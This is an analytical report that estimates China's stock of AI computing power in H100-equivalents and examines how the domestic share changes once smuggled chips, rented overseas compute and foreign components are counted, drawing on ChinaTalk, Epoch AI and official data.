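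The official national total is close to ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk's supply-side figure from April 2026 is about 1.8 million H100e, excluding rented overseas chips, and the official figure for the end of March converts to 1.9 million. This agreement is encouraging because the official figure doesn't depend on ChinaTalk's guesses about smuggling. But if the official total omits most smuggled chips, it must include several hundred thousand H100e that ChinaTalk missed.

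Installed chips may also be idle. In March 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* described a temporary surplus that followed a rush to develop large models in 2023. Many of the companies involved had stopped training new models, and demand for running models was not yet high enough to use all their chips. Chinese media also wrote about "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips. The surplus was expected to end in mid-2025, but reducing overcapacity remained a concern for the industry ministry, according to a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

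Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy in China's data centres alongside a shortage of capacity suited to AI, because developers had built many of the older facilities for small customers with ordinary servers. This empty space adds nothing to a count of chips unless officials record what a building was designed to hold. Idle chips, however, are included in the count. If operators leave Ascends idle more often than Nvidia chips, the domestic share of computing power in use is lower than the share installed, and the difference does not appear in the official total.

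### Working back from AI use

In April 2026 Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's computing power from how people use it. Corvino added up the chips needed for training and for running chatbots, business software, video generators, recommendation systems and surveillance.

| Step | Working | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running models at an average moment | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
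| Chips installed for that work | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum number installed | Sum of the two rows above | 558,000 |
| All chips in China | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% allows for quiet periods and spare capacity. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity. The 20% is meant to cover every other chip China has bought, including those in transit, in newly built clusters or in reserve.

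The last step, dividing by 20%, multiplies the result by five. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and a range that others commonly suggest. Using 10% instead gives 5.6 million H100e, and 30% gives 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips working at a given moment, but many of the 558,000 chips are idle at any given moment. The number working is 237,000 plus the average number used for training. The 298 million hours of training would occupy about 34,000 chips if spread evenly over a year. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's total.

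Several of the earlier inputs are also guesses. Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. Recommendation systems account for another 30,000, although many of these systems run on other kinds of chip. For business use, the largest category, Corvino started with OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, added a rough allowance for other American companies, and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American level.

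The training figure starts from firmer evidence, DeepSeek's report that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. Corvino raised this by half to allow for underreporting. At the raised figure, the national budget of 298 million hours would cover about 71 such runs a year, divided among large and small laboratories, state bodies, and developers of video models and self-driving cars. The number of runs for each group is again a matter of judgement.

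Chinese statistics on token use allow a further check. Officials say that daily use reached 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, according to an article on the Fujian provincial government's website (2026). To convert business use into chips, Corvino assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that speed, 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, about 30 times Corvino's figure for all uses.

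The assumed speed is almost certainly too low. In Huawei's own test, a 910C generated nearly 2,000 tokens a second, or about 9 million an hour per H100e. Corvino's estimate for casual users implies a higher speed, about 12.5 million an hour. At Huawei's speed, the official volume would need about 660,000 H100e. The true requirement is probably smaller, because systems process prompt tokens much faster than they generate new ones. Corvino appears to have greatly underestimated both the number of tokens and the number each chip can handle. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing which models process the tokens.

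This estimate and ChinaTalk's supply-side total are both about 2.8 million H100e, but they count different chips. The supply-side total includes a million H100e of rented overseas chips, while Corvino's 20% refers to chips that China has purchased. The comparable supply figure is therefore 1.8 million, just below the bottom of Corvino's range. ChinaTalk was struck by the match, and the two writers compared their numbers only after finishing, so neither adjusted a result to fit the other. But even a like-for-like match at 2.8 million would be weak evidence, because the choice of utilisation rate alone can move the result from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

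The method is even less suited to forecasting, because it assumes a fixed ratio between AI use and chips. Corvino calculated that if inference grew fivefold during 2026, the method would imply 11 million H100e by the end of the year. China would have to add over 8 million, more than nine times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. Token use has grown far faster than the supply of chips, so companies must be getting more tokens from each chip, using smaller models or leaving fewer chips idle.

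### Rented overseas compute

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which neither satellite studies of China nor the official total would cover. ChinaTalk estimates this overseas compute at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than its estimate for Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips or legal imports.

Southeast Asia contributes the most to ChinaTalk's Monte Carlo estimate, which gives each known project a range of possible sizes. The most important uncertain input is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also covers projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in the region, and a few smaller facilities with known chip counts, such as one used by INF Tech. For the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and other reports.

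It then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered sites. The same kind of step went wrong with Trainium2 and makes the smuggling estimates so wide. Finding more sites would help only if researchers could also tell how many remained undiscovered.

Cloud companies could answer much of the question from their own records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers how much of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. Their answers would still leave out the smaller specialised cloud companies, which ChinaTalk considers the least understood part of the market. A Chinese customer may also sign up through a foreign subsidiary, so a provider that checks only billing addresses could miss it.

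*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses public evidence, which only narrows the amount to between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is based on reported deals, and the upper bound on the computing power left after American laboratories have rented theirs. The paper's best guess is close to the lower bound, provided that the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million is about 50% above the lower bound. That is a reasonable allowance for unreported deals, but it cannot be demonstrated from either source.

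Data-centre leases suggest that the lower bound is now too low. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese internet companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. If Nvidia chips filled all of that space and used half of its power, they would amount to 1.4 million H100e if they were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were B200s. The companies probably haven't filled the space yet, and some of it will serve ordinary computing. But the leases do not include the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

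ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the overseas sites. This argument is not very convincing, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. A commenter on the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would affect some training data and services for users in China, but not a model trained on public text.

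The US licensing rule of November 2026 may lead to better numbers, because applications from large operators should give US officials a list of sites and customers. Outside analysts will benefit only if the government publishes totals, and those totals will omit operators that ignore the rule.

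## The domestic share under different definitions

ChinaTalk's April 2026 supply-side count covers chips from Chinese designers, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent overseas.

| Source | H100e | ChinaTalk's range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
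| Rented overseas compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The domestic share depends on how many of the foreign sources go into the denominator.

| Chips counted | Working | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic and legally imported | 904,000 ÷ 1,367,000 | 66% |
| All chips inside China (adds smuggled chips) | 904,000 ÷ 1,819,000 | 50% |
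| All chips that Chinese companies can use (adds rented compute) | 904,000 ÷ 2,845,000 | 32% |

Every row uses the same figure for Chinese production, so the domestic share falls from 66% to 32% only because the denominator changes. Depending on the definition, an analyst could accurately report that either two-thirds or one-third of China's AI computing power is domestic.

The second and third rows also depend on which estimates are used. With Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips, the domestic share of chips inside China is 45%. It rises to 55% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (290,000) and falls to 30% at the high end (1.6 million). The amount of rented compute is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, which would put the domestic share in the last row between 36% and 8%.

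These shares describe the end of 2025 better than April 2026. ChinaTalk's Huawei count equals Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025, and its smuggling estimate also stops in December 2025. The legal imports exclude orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which regulators had not yet cleared.

### The same calculation with Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI's own figures give a domestic share of about 40% for chips inside China, ten percentage points below ChinaTalk's. The table shows the steps between the two figures. It uses the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales table for Huawei, Epoch AI's later estimate for Cambricon, and ChinaTalk's total for legal imports.

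| Step | Domestic (H100e) | All chips in China (H100e) | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's figures | 904,000 | 1,819,000 | 50% |
| Use Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 904,000 | 2,027,000 | 45% |
| Remove eight designers that Epoch AI does not track | 745,000 | 1,868,000 | 40% |
| Use Epoch AI's totals for Huawei and Cambricon | 743,000 | 1,866,000 | 40% |

Smuggling and the choice of which designers to count each account for about half of the gap. Epoch AI believes that the designers it leaves out together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, so omitting them hardly affects a world total. But the eight Chinese companies it leaves out account for 18% of ChinaTalk's domestic figure.

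Conversion factors explain almost none of the gap, because ChinaTalk took its Huawei factors from Epoch AI. The factors differ only for the Ascend 910B, where ChinaTalk applied the 2025 factor of 0.336 to every unit, while Epoch AI's table has 0.354 for 2024. This lowers ChinaTalk's total by about 7,000 H100e, while its higher Cambricon count raises the total by 9,000 H100e.

Without smuggled chips, Epoch AI's figures give 62%. Leaving out Cambricon too, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does, lowers this to about 60%.

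### Shipments and stock

The next table compares each year's shipments with the stock at the end of that year. It covers Huawei, Cambricon, legal Nvidia sales and Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggling. It omits AMD's chips because the dates of AMD's sales to China are unclear, but including them would change the final stock share by only about one percentage point.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
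| Domestic shipments (H100e) | 187,000 | 556,000 |
| Legal Nvidia shipments (H100e) | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips (H100e) | 159,000 | 480,000 |
| **Domestic share of shipments, without smuggling** | 56% | 87% |
| **Domestic share of shipments, with smuggling** | 38% | 50% |
| **Domestic share of year-end stock, without smuggling** | 34% | 63% |
| **Domestic share of year-end stock, with smuggling** | 26% | 40% |

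The domestic share for 2025 ranges from 40% to 87% in the same data, depending on the definition. Domestic chips made up 87% of that year's legal and domestic shipments, but 40% of all AI chips in the country at the end of the year.

Domestic shipments and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling both tripled in 2025, so Chinese designers supplied about 1.2 times as much computing power as smugglers in both 2024 and 2025. The domestic share of all shipments rose from 38% to 50% because legal sales of the H20 collapsed.

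The best figures for 2026 are partly forecasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in the full year. If T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon keep the unit shares IDC gave them for the first half, they would add roughly 130,000. Known licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 come to about 70,000 H100e, and trade records suggest smuggled servers could supply around 500,000.

| Foreign chips counted | Domestic share of 2026 supply |
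|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 94% |
| Licensed H200s and smuggled chips | 64% |
| The same, plus the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong | 46% |

On the same assumptions, the domestic share of the stock would rise from 45% at the end of 2025 to 53% at the end of 2026. If Beijing let in the Hong Kong chips, the share at the end of 2026 would be 46%, almost unchanged from a year earlier, even though new domestic supply would more than double the domestic stock.

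These calculations leave out the unidentified Nvidia cards in IDC's count for the first half of 2026. Huawei could also miss Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for the year. 凤凰网 reports that Huawei's first-half shipments rose to 572,000 from just over 300,000 a year earlier, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach the forecast.

### Which uncertainty matters most

In the table below, one of ChinaTalk's inputs at a time moves from the bottom of its range to the top, while the others stay at their central values.

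| Input | Share of chips inside China (central value 50%) | Share including rented compute (central value 32%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 58% to 33% | 35% to 24% |
| Chinese designers | 38% to 55% | 22% to 36% |
| Rented overseas compute | No effect | 37% to 25% |
| Legal imports | 52% to 47% | 33% to 31% |

For chips inside China, uncertainty about smuggling affects the domestic share most, moving it by about 25 percentage points. Epoch AI's interval for smuggling moves the share by nearly as much, so smuggling matters most whichever of the two estimates is right. Better data on legal imports would barely narrow the range.

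Once rented compute is included, the domestic count becomes the largest source of uncertainty by a small margin. Its range is also hard to interpret. ChinaTalk attributes most of the range to conversion factors, especially Huawei's, and the rest to unit counts. Epoch AI warns that the Huawei unit ranges in its table are "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue model for the company.

All of these ranges assume that peak arithmetic speed is the right unit. Weighting chips by memory bandwidth instead can change the domestic share as much as going from the lowest to the highest smuggling estimate does, as the H20 shows.

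### Combining the intervals

ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, runs from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. Its smuggling range adds the ends for 2024 and 2025 in the same way. ChinaTalk describes both as 90% ranges, but they are probably too wide.

If a 90% interval has equal tails, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below it. The total would typically be as low as the sum of the four lower ends only if all four estimates were far too high. If their errors were independent, the chance that all four true values lay below their intervals would be 1 in 160,000.

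A rough way to combine independent errors is to square the distance from each estimate to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a total of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million H100e. Applying the same method to the ratio of domestic to foreign chips gives a domestic share of roughly 30% to 60% for chips inside China, and 20% to 40% when rented compute is included.

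Adding the ends of the ranges is much more accurate when their errors are correlated. Epoch AI's table has eight ranges for Huawei in 2025, one for each of two chips in each quarter. The low ends add up to 437,000 H100e and the high ends to 640,000, which is only slightly wider than Epoch AI's published interval for the year, 450,000 to 620,000. Independent errors would imply about 490,000 to 570,000. The wider published interval makes more sense, because a wrong guess about the 910C's speed affects every quarter.

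Epoch AI faced the same problem in its smuggling model. It divided 2025 into periods before, during and after the H20 ban, and found that drawing a separate value for each made the annual range too narrow, so it added a random factor that raises or lowers all three values together.

Errors can also offset each other. Mistaking rented chips in Malaysia for smuggled ones would distort the domestic share of chips inside China, but not the share that includes rented compute.

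Domestic chips appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the share, so both must use the same domestic figure. Dividing ChinaTalk's lowest domestic figure by its highest total gives 12%, and dividing its highest domestic figure by its lowest total gives 61%. Neither result is possible within ChinaTalk's ranges. The 12% result, for example, comes from counting 560,000 H100e of domestic chips in the numerator and 1.1 million in the denominator. A simulation avoids this by using the same draw in both places.

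### How much of the evidence is independent

For most chips, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI do not provide separate counts. ChinaTalk's totals for the A800, H800 and H20 exactly match the sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Its Huawei numbers also come from Epoch AI, which relied heavily on Patel and colleagues.

An error at the start of this chain therefore affects both counts. If Bernstein is right about Huawei's output in 2025, both domestic totals are about 140,000 H100e too high. The domestic share of chips inside China would fall from 50% to 46% in ChinaTalk's count and from 40% to 35% in Epoch AI's. The two counts would still appear to support each other about as well as before.

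The smuggling estimates share a starting point in CNAS's work, and they also share reviewers. Epoch AI thanks ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria and the two CNAS researchers for comments on its report. Their comments probably improved Epoch's estimate but also made it less independent.

Averaging the two shares and claiming a smaller error would be a mistake. The official capacity total is a more independent check, but only on the amount of computing power inside China.

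### Retired chips and chips awaiting installation

Neither count deducts failed or retired chips. This omission could affect China's domestic share more than it affects the world total, because nearly all the old chips in these counts are foreign. The Huawei data start only in 2024, and the A100s, A800s, H800s and early AMD chips that China bought before then come to about 218,000 H100e, or 12% of ChinaTalk's total inside the country.

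Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips typically last three to six years, so some A100s have probably reached the end of their lifespan. The table shows how removing different groups of chips from ChinaTalk's count changes the domestic share.

| Chips removed | Domestic share inside China |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| All A100s | 51% |
| A quarter of smuggled chips | 53% |
| All foreign chips bought before 2024 | 56% |

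The last row is more an upper limit than a realistic case, since many H800s should still be working. Smuggled chips are newer but harder to repair. The Ascends may also fail at a high rate, which would lower the domestic share, but Huawei has published no figures that would show whether they do.

Installation delays have the opposite effect, because the newest chips are more often domestic. Epoch AI generally counts an Nvidia or AMD chip when the designer records the sale, which may be when a server assembler receives the chip. The assembler then builds and delivers the server, and installing it in a data centre can take weeks or months more.

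If every chip took three months to enter service, the chips running at the end of 2025 would exclude about 132,000 H100e of Ascends and 78,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The domestic share would be 48% instead of 50%, or 46% with a six-month delay. The effects of retirements and delays therefore partly cancel, and each is a smaller problem than smuggling.

### Does the demand-side estimate confirm the total?

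ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the supply and demand estimates as converging on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. Only the supply total includes rented compute. Without it, the two estimates would match only if Corvino had assumed that 31% of purchased chips were working at any moment, slightly above the 10–30% that ChinaTalk gives as plausible.

Some agreement was also likely by chance. If every utilisation rate between 10% and 30% had been equally likely, the demand estimate would have had a one in five chance of falling within 10% of the supply estimate, whatever the true total. The match still makes some extreme totals less plausible. If the total were 10 million H100e, for example, Chinese companies would have to be leaving far more chips idle than Corvino thought, or using far more computing power than he found.

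Even a perfect match between totals would not confirm the domestic share. If ChinaTalk had overcounted chips from Chinese designers by 300,000 H100e and undercounted smuggled chips by the same amount, correcting both errors would leave its total unchanged but lower the domestic share of chips inside China from 50% to 33%.

### What a published share should state

Anyone publishing a domestic share should give:

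- the date, and whether the share covers stock or a period's shipments
- whether the total includes smuggled chips and rented overseas compute
- which Chinese designers the numerator covers, and whether "domestic" refers to design or production
- the domestic and total amounts in H100e, with the conversion factors behind them
- an interval, with an explanation of how the errors were combined
- the version of any database used, since Epoch AI's January 2026 revision raised the computing power of Google's chips by 36% while adding only 5% to their number

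## What the share says about China's compute independence

A country has independent computing power if it could keep adding AI chips, and keep using them for its most demanding work, after foreign suppliers cut it off. The domestic share can rise simply because imports fall, and a Chinese-designed chip may depend on foreign parts and machines, so a share of 50% would not necessarily mean that China is halfway to independence.

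### Fewer imports, higher share

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.84 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 743,000 came from Chinese designers. The table varies the number of foreign chips that arrived during 2025 and holds Chinese output constant.

| Foreign chips arriving in 2025 | China's stock at year-end | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 million H100e | 58% |
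| 560,000 H100e, as estimated | 1.84 million H100e | 40% |
| The same, plus 1 million H200s | 2.84 million H100e | 26% |

A perfect blockade would have raised the domestic share by 18 percentage points and cost China 30% of its computing power.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures, Huawei seems to have overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power more because of its own growth than because of the pause in official Nvidia exports, which Epoch AI gave as the reason. By the end of 2025, Huawei had supplied about 710,000 H100e, compared with 440,000 from legal Nvidia sales. If Nvidia had kept selling at its 2024 pace, its total would have been only about 500,000. But when Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is included, China had about 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips, well ahead of Huawei's total.

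Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025, despite Huawei's rise, while Google alone owned about 25%. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Huawei supplied roughly 60% of the Chinese companies' computing power, so its chips in China made up about 3% of the world total.

China's stock of AI computing power grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, or about 2.2-fold without smuggled chips. World sales of AI computing power were growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a stock built up from such sales grows at the same rate. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China kept pace with the world only because of smuggled chips, which US rules barred it from buying.

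The domestic share could rise even as China's chip production falls further behind the rest of the world's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If all imports and smuggling stopped, Chinese designs would make up 100% of the country's new chips in both years.

### Chinese designs with foreign parts

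The domestic production share is a stricter test because it counts only chips that also have Chinese logic dies and memory. Huawei's 2026 output is the easiest to recount by this measure, because Epoch AI modelled each source of memory separately.

| Source of memory | Chips | Units | H100e | Part of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly all Chinese | 950PRs and most 950DTs | 990,000 | 500,000 | 57% |
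| Foreign stockpile or smuggling | 910Cs and the other 950DTs | 510,000 | 379,000 | 43% |

The split is almost the same by memory bandwidth, at 56% to 44%. The 57% is an upper limit, because three-quarters of it comes from the 950PR, and Epoch AI has only indirect evidence that this chip's memory is Chinese. If the memory came from abroad, the Chinese part would fall to 14%.

Requiring the logic dies to be domestic too would probably change the recount little. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but the recount already excludes that chip because of its memory. Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC.

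Hardly any of the Ascend chips Huawei produced in 2025 could count as fully domestic. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and it estimates that China made virtually no high-bandwidth memory that year. Even if SMIC made the dies in many other chips, nearly all of them would still have needed foreign memory. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's suggestion that the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 covered only those made entirely in China.

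Applying both definitions to China's total supply, with smuggled chips included, gives very different shares.

| | Designer share | Production share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 shipments | 50% | 0–3% |
| 2026 supply (forecast) | 64% | 32–40% |
| Stock at the end of 2026 (forecast) | 53% | 14–23% |

The production shares are based on the assumptions that none of Huawei's chips before 2026 were fully Chinese and that all the possibly Chinese memory in 2026 is Chinese. The low end of each range excludes all chips from other Chinese designers, because the origin of their parts is unclear, and the high end includes them all.

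A rising production share can mislead in the same way as a rising designer share. If smuggling ended after Huawei had used up its foreign stockpile, the company would have only Chinese memory. Its production share would approach 100%, but at 2026 rates its output would fall from 880,000 H100e to 500,000.

Huawei was already claiming independence in August 2025. In a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, board member Tao Jingwen said the company had built a fully independent ecosystem, from computing power to databases and software tools, that did not rely on the United States. The claim is more plausible for the software than for the chips. The foreign parts in the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, but US rules had already cut off Huawei's legal access to them.

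### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

Even a chip with Chinese logic and memory is made with foreign machines. Epoch AI notes that the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the world's advanced lithography machines. China is trying to develop its own, but Epoch AI does not expect it to succeed until after 2030.

Huawei's long-term plans also depend on imported equipment. The company intends to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030 to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI lists the main suppliers for eight steps in this process, and most are American, Japanese or European. US export controls leave five of the eight steps unrestricted, including bonding the dies together.

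China can therefore buy many of these machines, but it still depends on the companies that make them. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. If Chinese factories are stocking up before switching to local suppliers, Besi's sales could rise even as China becomes less dependent in the long run.

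A ban on equipment would affect output more slowly than a ban on memory, because the machines SMIC has already installed can keep working, at least while it can repair them. Adding capacity would become harder. IFP wants the US to stop all exports of the immersion lithography machines that China needs to make advanced AI chips.

The US has also tightened access to foreign factories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule gives foreign foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest controls. A Chinese designer that lost a foreign foundry this way would have to compete for SMIC's capacity. The production share could then rise while the total number of Chinese-designed chips fell.

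### Training and inference on Chinese chips

A laboratory may own thousands of Chinese chips and still rely on Nvidia's to train its models. Epoch AI looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

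DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train its R2 model on Ascends. The evidence on its next major model, V4, is less clear. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines what is known about V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage.

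The training stage matters because each stage uses chips differently. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, all the chips in the cluster repeatedly update one model and must exchange data to do so. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers is a form of inference, and separate groups of chips can do it independently.

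According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. If they were all Ascend 950s, they would equal about 8,000 H100e. Cunningham estimates that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's users at current demand and do much of its later-stage training. The allocation is not evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips.

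The evidence on inference is stronger. When DeepSeek released its Ascend code in December 2026, it said the chips were already handling large volumes of real user traffic, 凤凰网 reports. The accompanying operating figures cover only two hours, according to TechNode, and the code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek did not say what fraction of its traffic ran on Ascend chips. The announcement is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a large commercial service, but not that DeepSeek could operate without Nvidia. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

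Huawei also runs many Ascends in its own cloud. In his August 2025 speech, Tao said that Huawei had installed more than 238,000 of them in Guizhou province, with a combined 75.8 exaFLOP/s. That is 318 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches the 910B's 16-bit speed, and the total converts to about 77,000 H100e. The number of customers using Huawei's Ascend cloud services had risen from 321 to 1,714 in a year, though this doesn't measure how heavily they use the chips.

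### Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster

The boldest claim about training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company. By June 2026, it had announced that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham tested the claim by estimating how much computation the model needed.

LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

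6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950, and suggests the 64 GB 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumes the chips achieved 30% of peak speed, the figure Huawei reported for a smaller Ascend cluster, and allows for time lost to failures. On these assumptions, the run would have needed about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly a month on 50,000 chips.

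Meituan's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Meituan says it completed the run without returning to an earlier saved version, but it has not published the duration, the failure rate or how much of the chips' peak speed it achieved. Independent benchmarks put LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. The cluster's 50,000 910Bs come to only about 17,000 H100e.

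If Meituan did use 910Bs, TSMC may have made most of the chips' logic dies. The run would then be strong evidence that Chinese engineers can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but it would do little to show that Chinese factories could supply the chips for it.

### A lower share for training

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, the B300 in its usual rack system, is worth about two Ascend 950DTs in memory, three to five in inference, and eight to ten in large-scale training. The training estimate comes from a model of how clusters perform, not from a direct test. A GB300 has about five times the peak 8-bit speed of a 950DT, so an Ascend may do only about half as much training as its rating suggests. Halving the value of all domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count would lower the domestic share inside China from 50% to 33%.

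China may still be able to train a leading model on chips of its own design. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot has not said how much data it used, so this estimate assumes 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat. A run of that size would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 950DTs, and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

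The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, because researchers also test designs and train smaller versions. Cunningham therefore thinks a K3-sized programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. If these were all 950DTs, they would take up 16% to 31% of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could equip a few laboratories on this scale, but not every large Chinese developer.

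Other Chinese chips would be hard to add to the same cluster because each designer uses its own software and links between chips. They could still run experiments or serve users, which would leave more Ascends for the main training run. A national total in H100e treats all this computing power as interchangeable, so it overstates how much is available for any single training run.

### The dispute over chip sales

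Supporters and opponents of US chip sales to China disagree about how much those sales affect Chinese chip production. The Institute for Progress and McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that imports add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry. They reason that Huawei's output is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand, so an extra Nvidia chip would not replace an Ascend.

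McGuire calculated in December 2025 that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal 3 million H100e, 3.4 times Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the US would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, but at most 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

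Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60% and admitted that it could not keep up with demand, which suggests that supply, rather than a lack of customers, limits its sales. IFP expects the Chinese government to protect that demand whatever the US does, for example by requiring public bodies to buy Chinese chips.

Nvidia and other supporters of chip sales to China worry more about the long run. Geopolitechs quotes Jensen Huang as saying in August 2025 that without Nvidia, Chinese companies "will obviously have their own alternatives". Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that export controls protected Huawei from foreign competition and gave it the demand it needed to expand research and production.

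The best evidence for this side is in software. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that has long helped Nvidia: leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose problems that it can then fix. The controls make Chinese laboratories do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to rewrite its software for Ascends if it could have bought all the Blackwells it wanted. Epoch AI says that Huawei's loop is at an early stage and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

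It is less clear that renewed sales would reverse any of this. China's government named hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the main chip controls. AI Central points out that China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, well before Washington allowed case-by-case licences for the H200. The first controls preceded the fund and may have influenced its size. But AI Central argues that repeated US reversals taught Chinese planners not to count on American chips. If so, they would be unlikely to stop investing after another reversal.

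Selling chips also preserves little leverage, because chips that China already owns keep working after a ban. Renting them through the cloud preserves more, because a US cloud company can end a customer's access immediately.

### China's own limits on purchases

China's refusal to buy some Nvidia chips is a problem for both sides. McGuire called the rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. IFP expected Beijing's restrictions to be brief or to narrow, and expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s.

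Washington then offered the H200, and for most of 2026 Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. That fits a policy of protecting domestic chipmakers better than it fits McGuire's explanation. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwells, but if it mainly wanted computing power, it would probably have taken the H200s while it waited.

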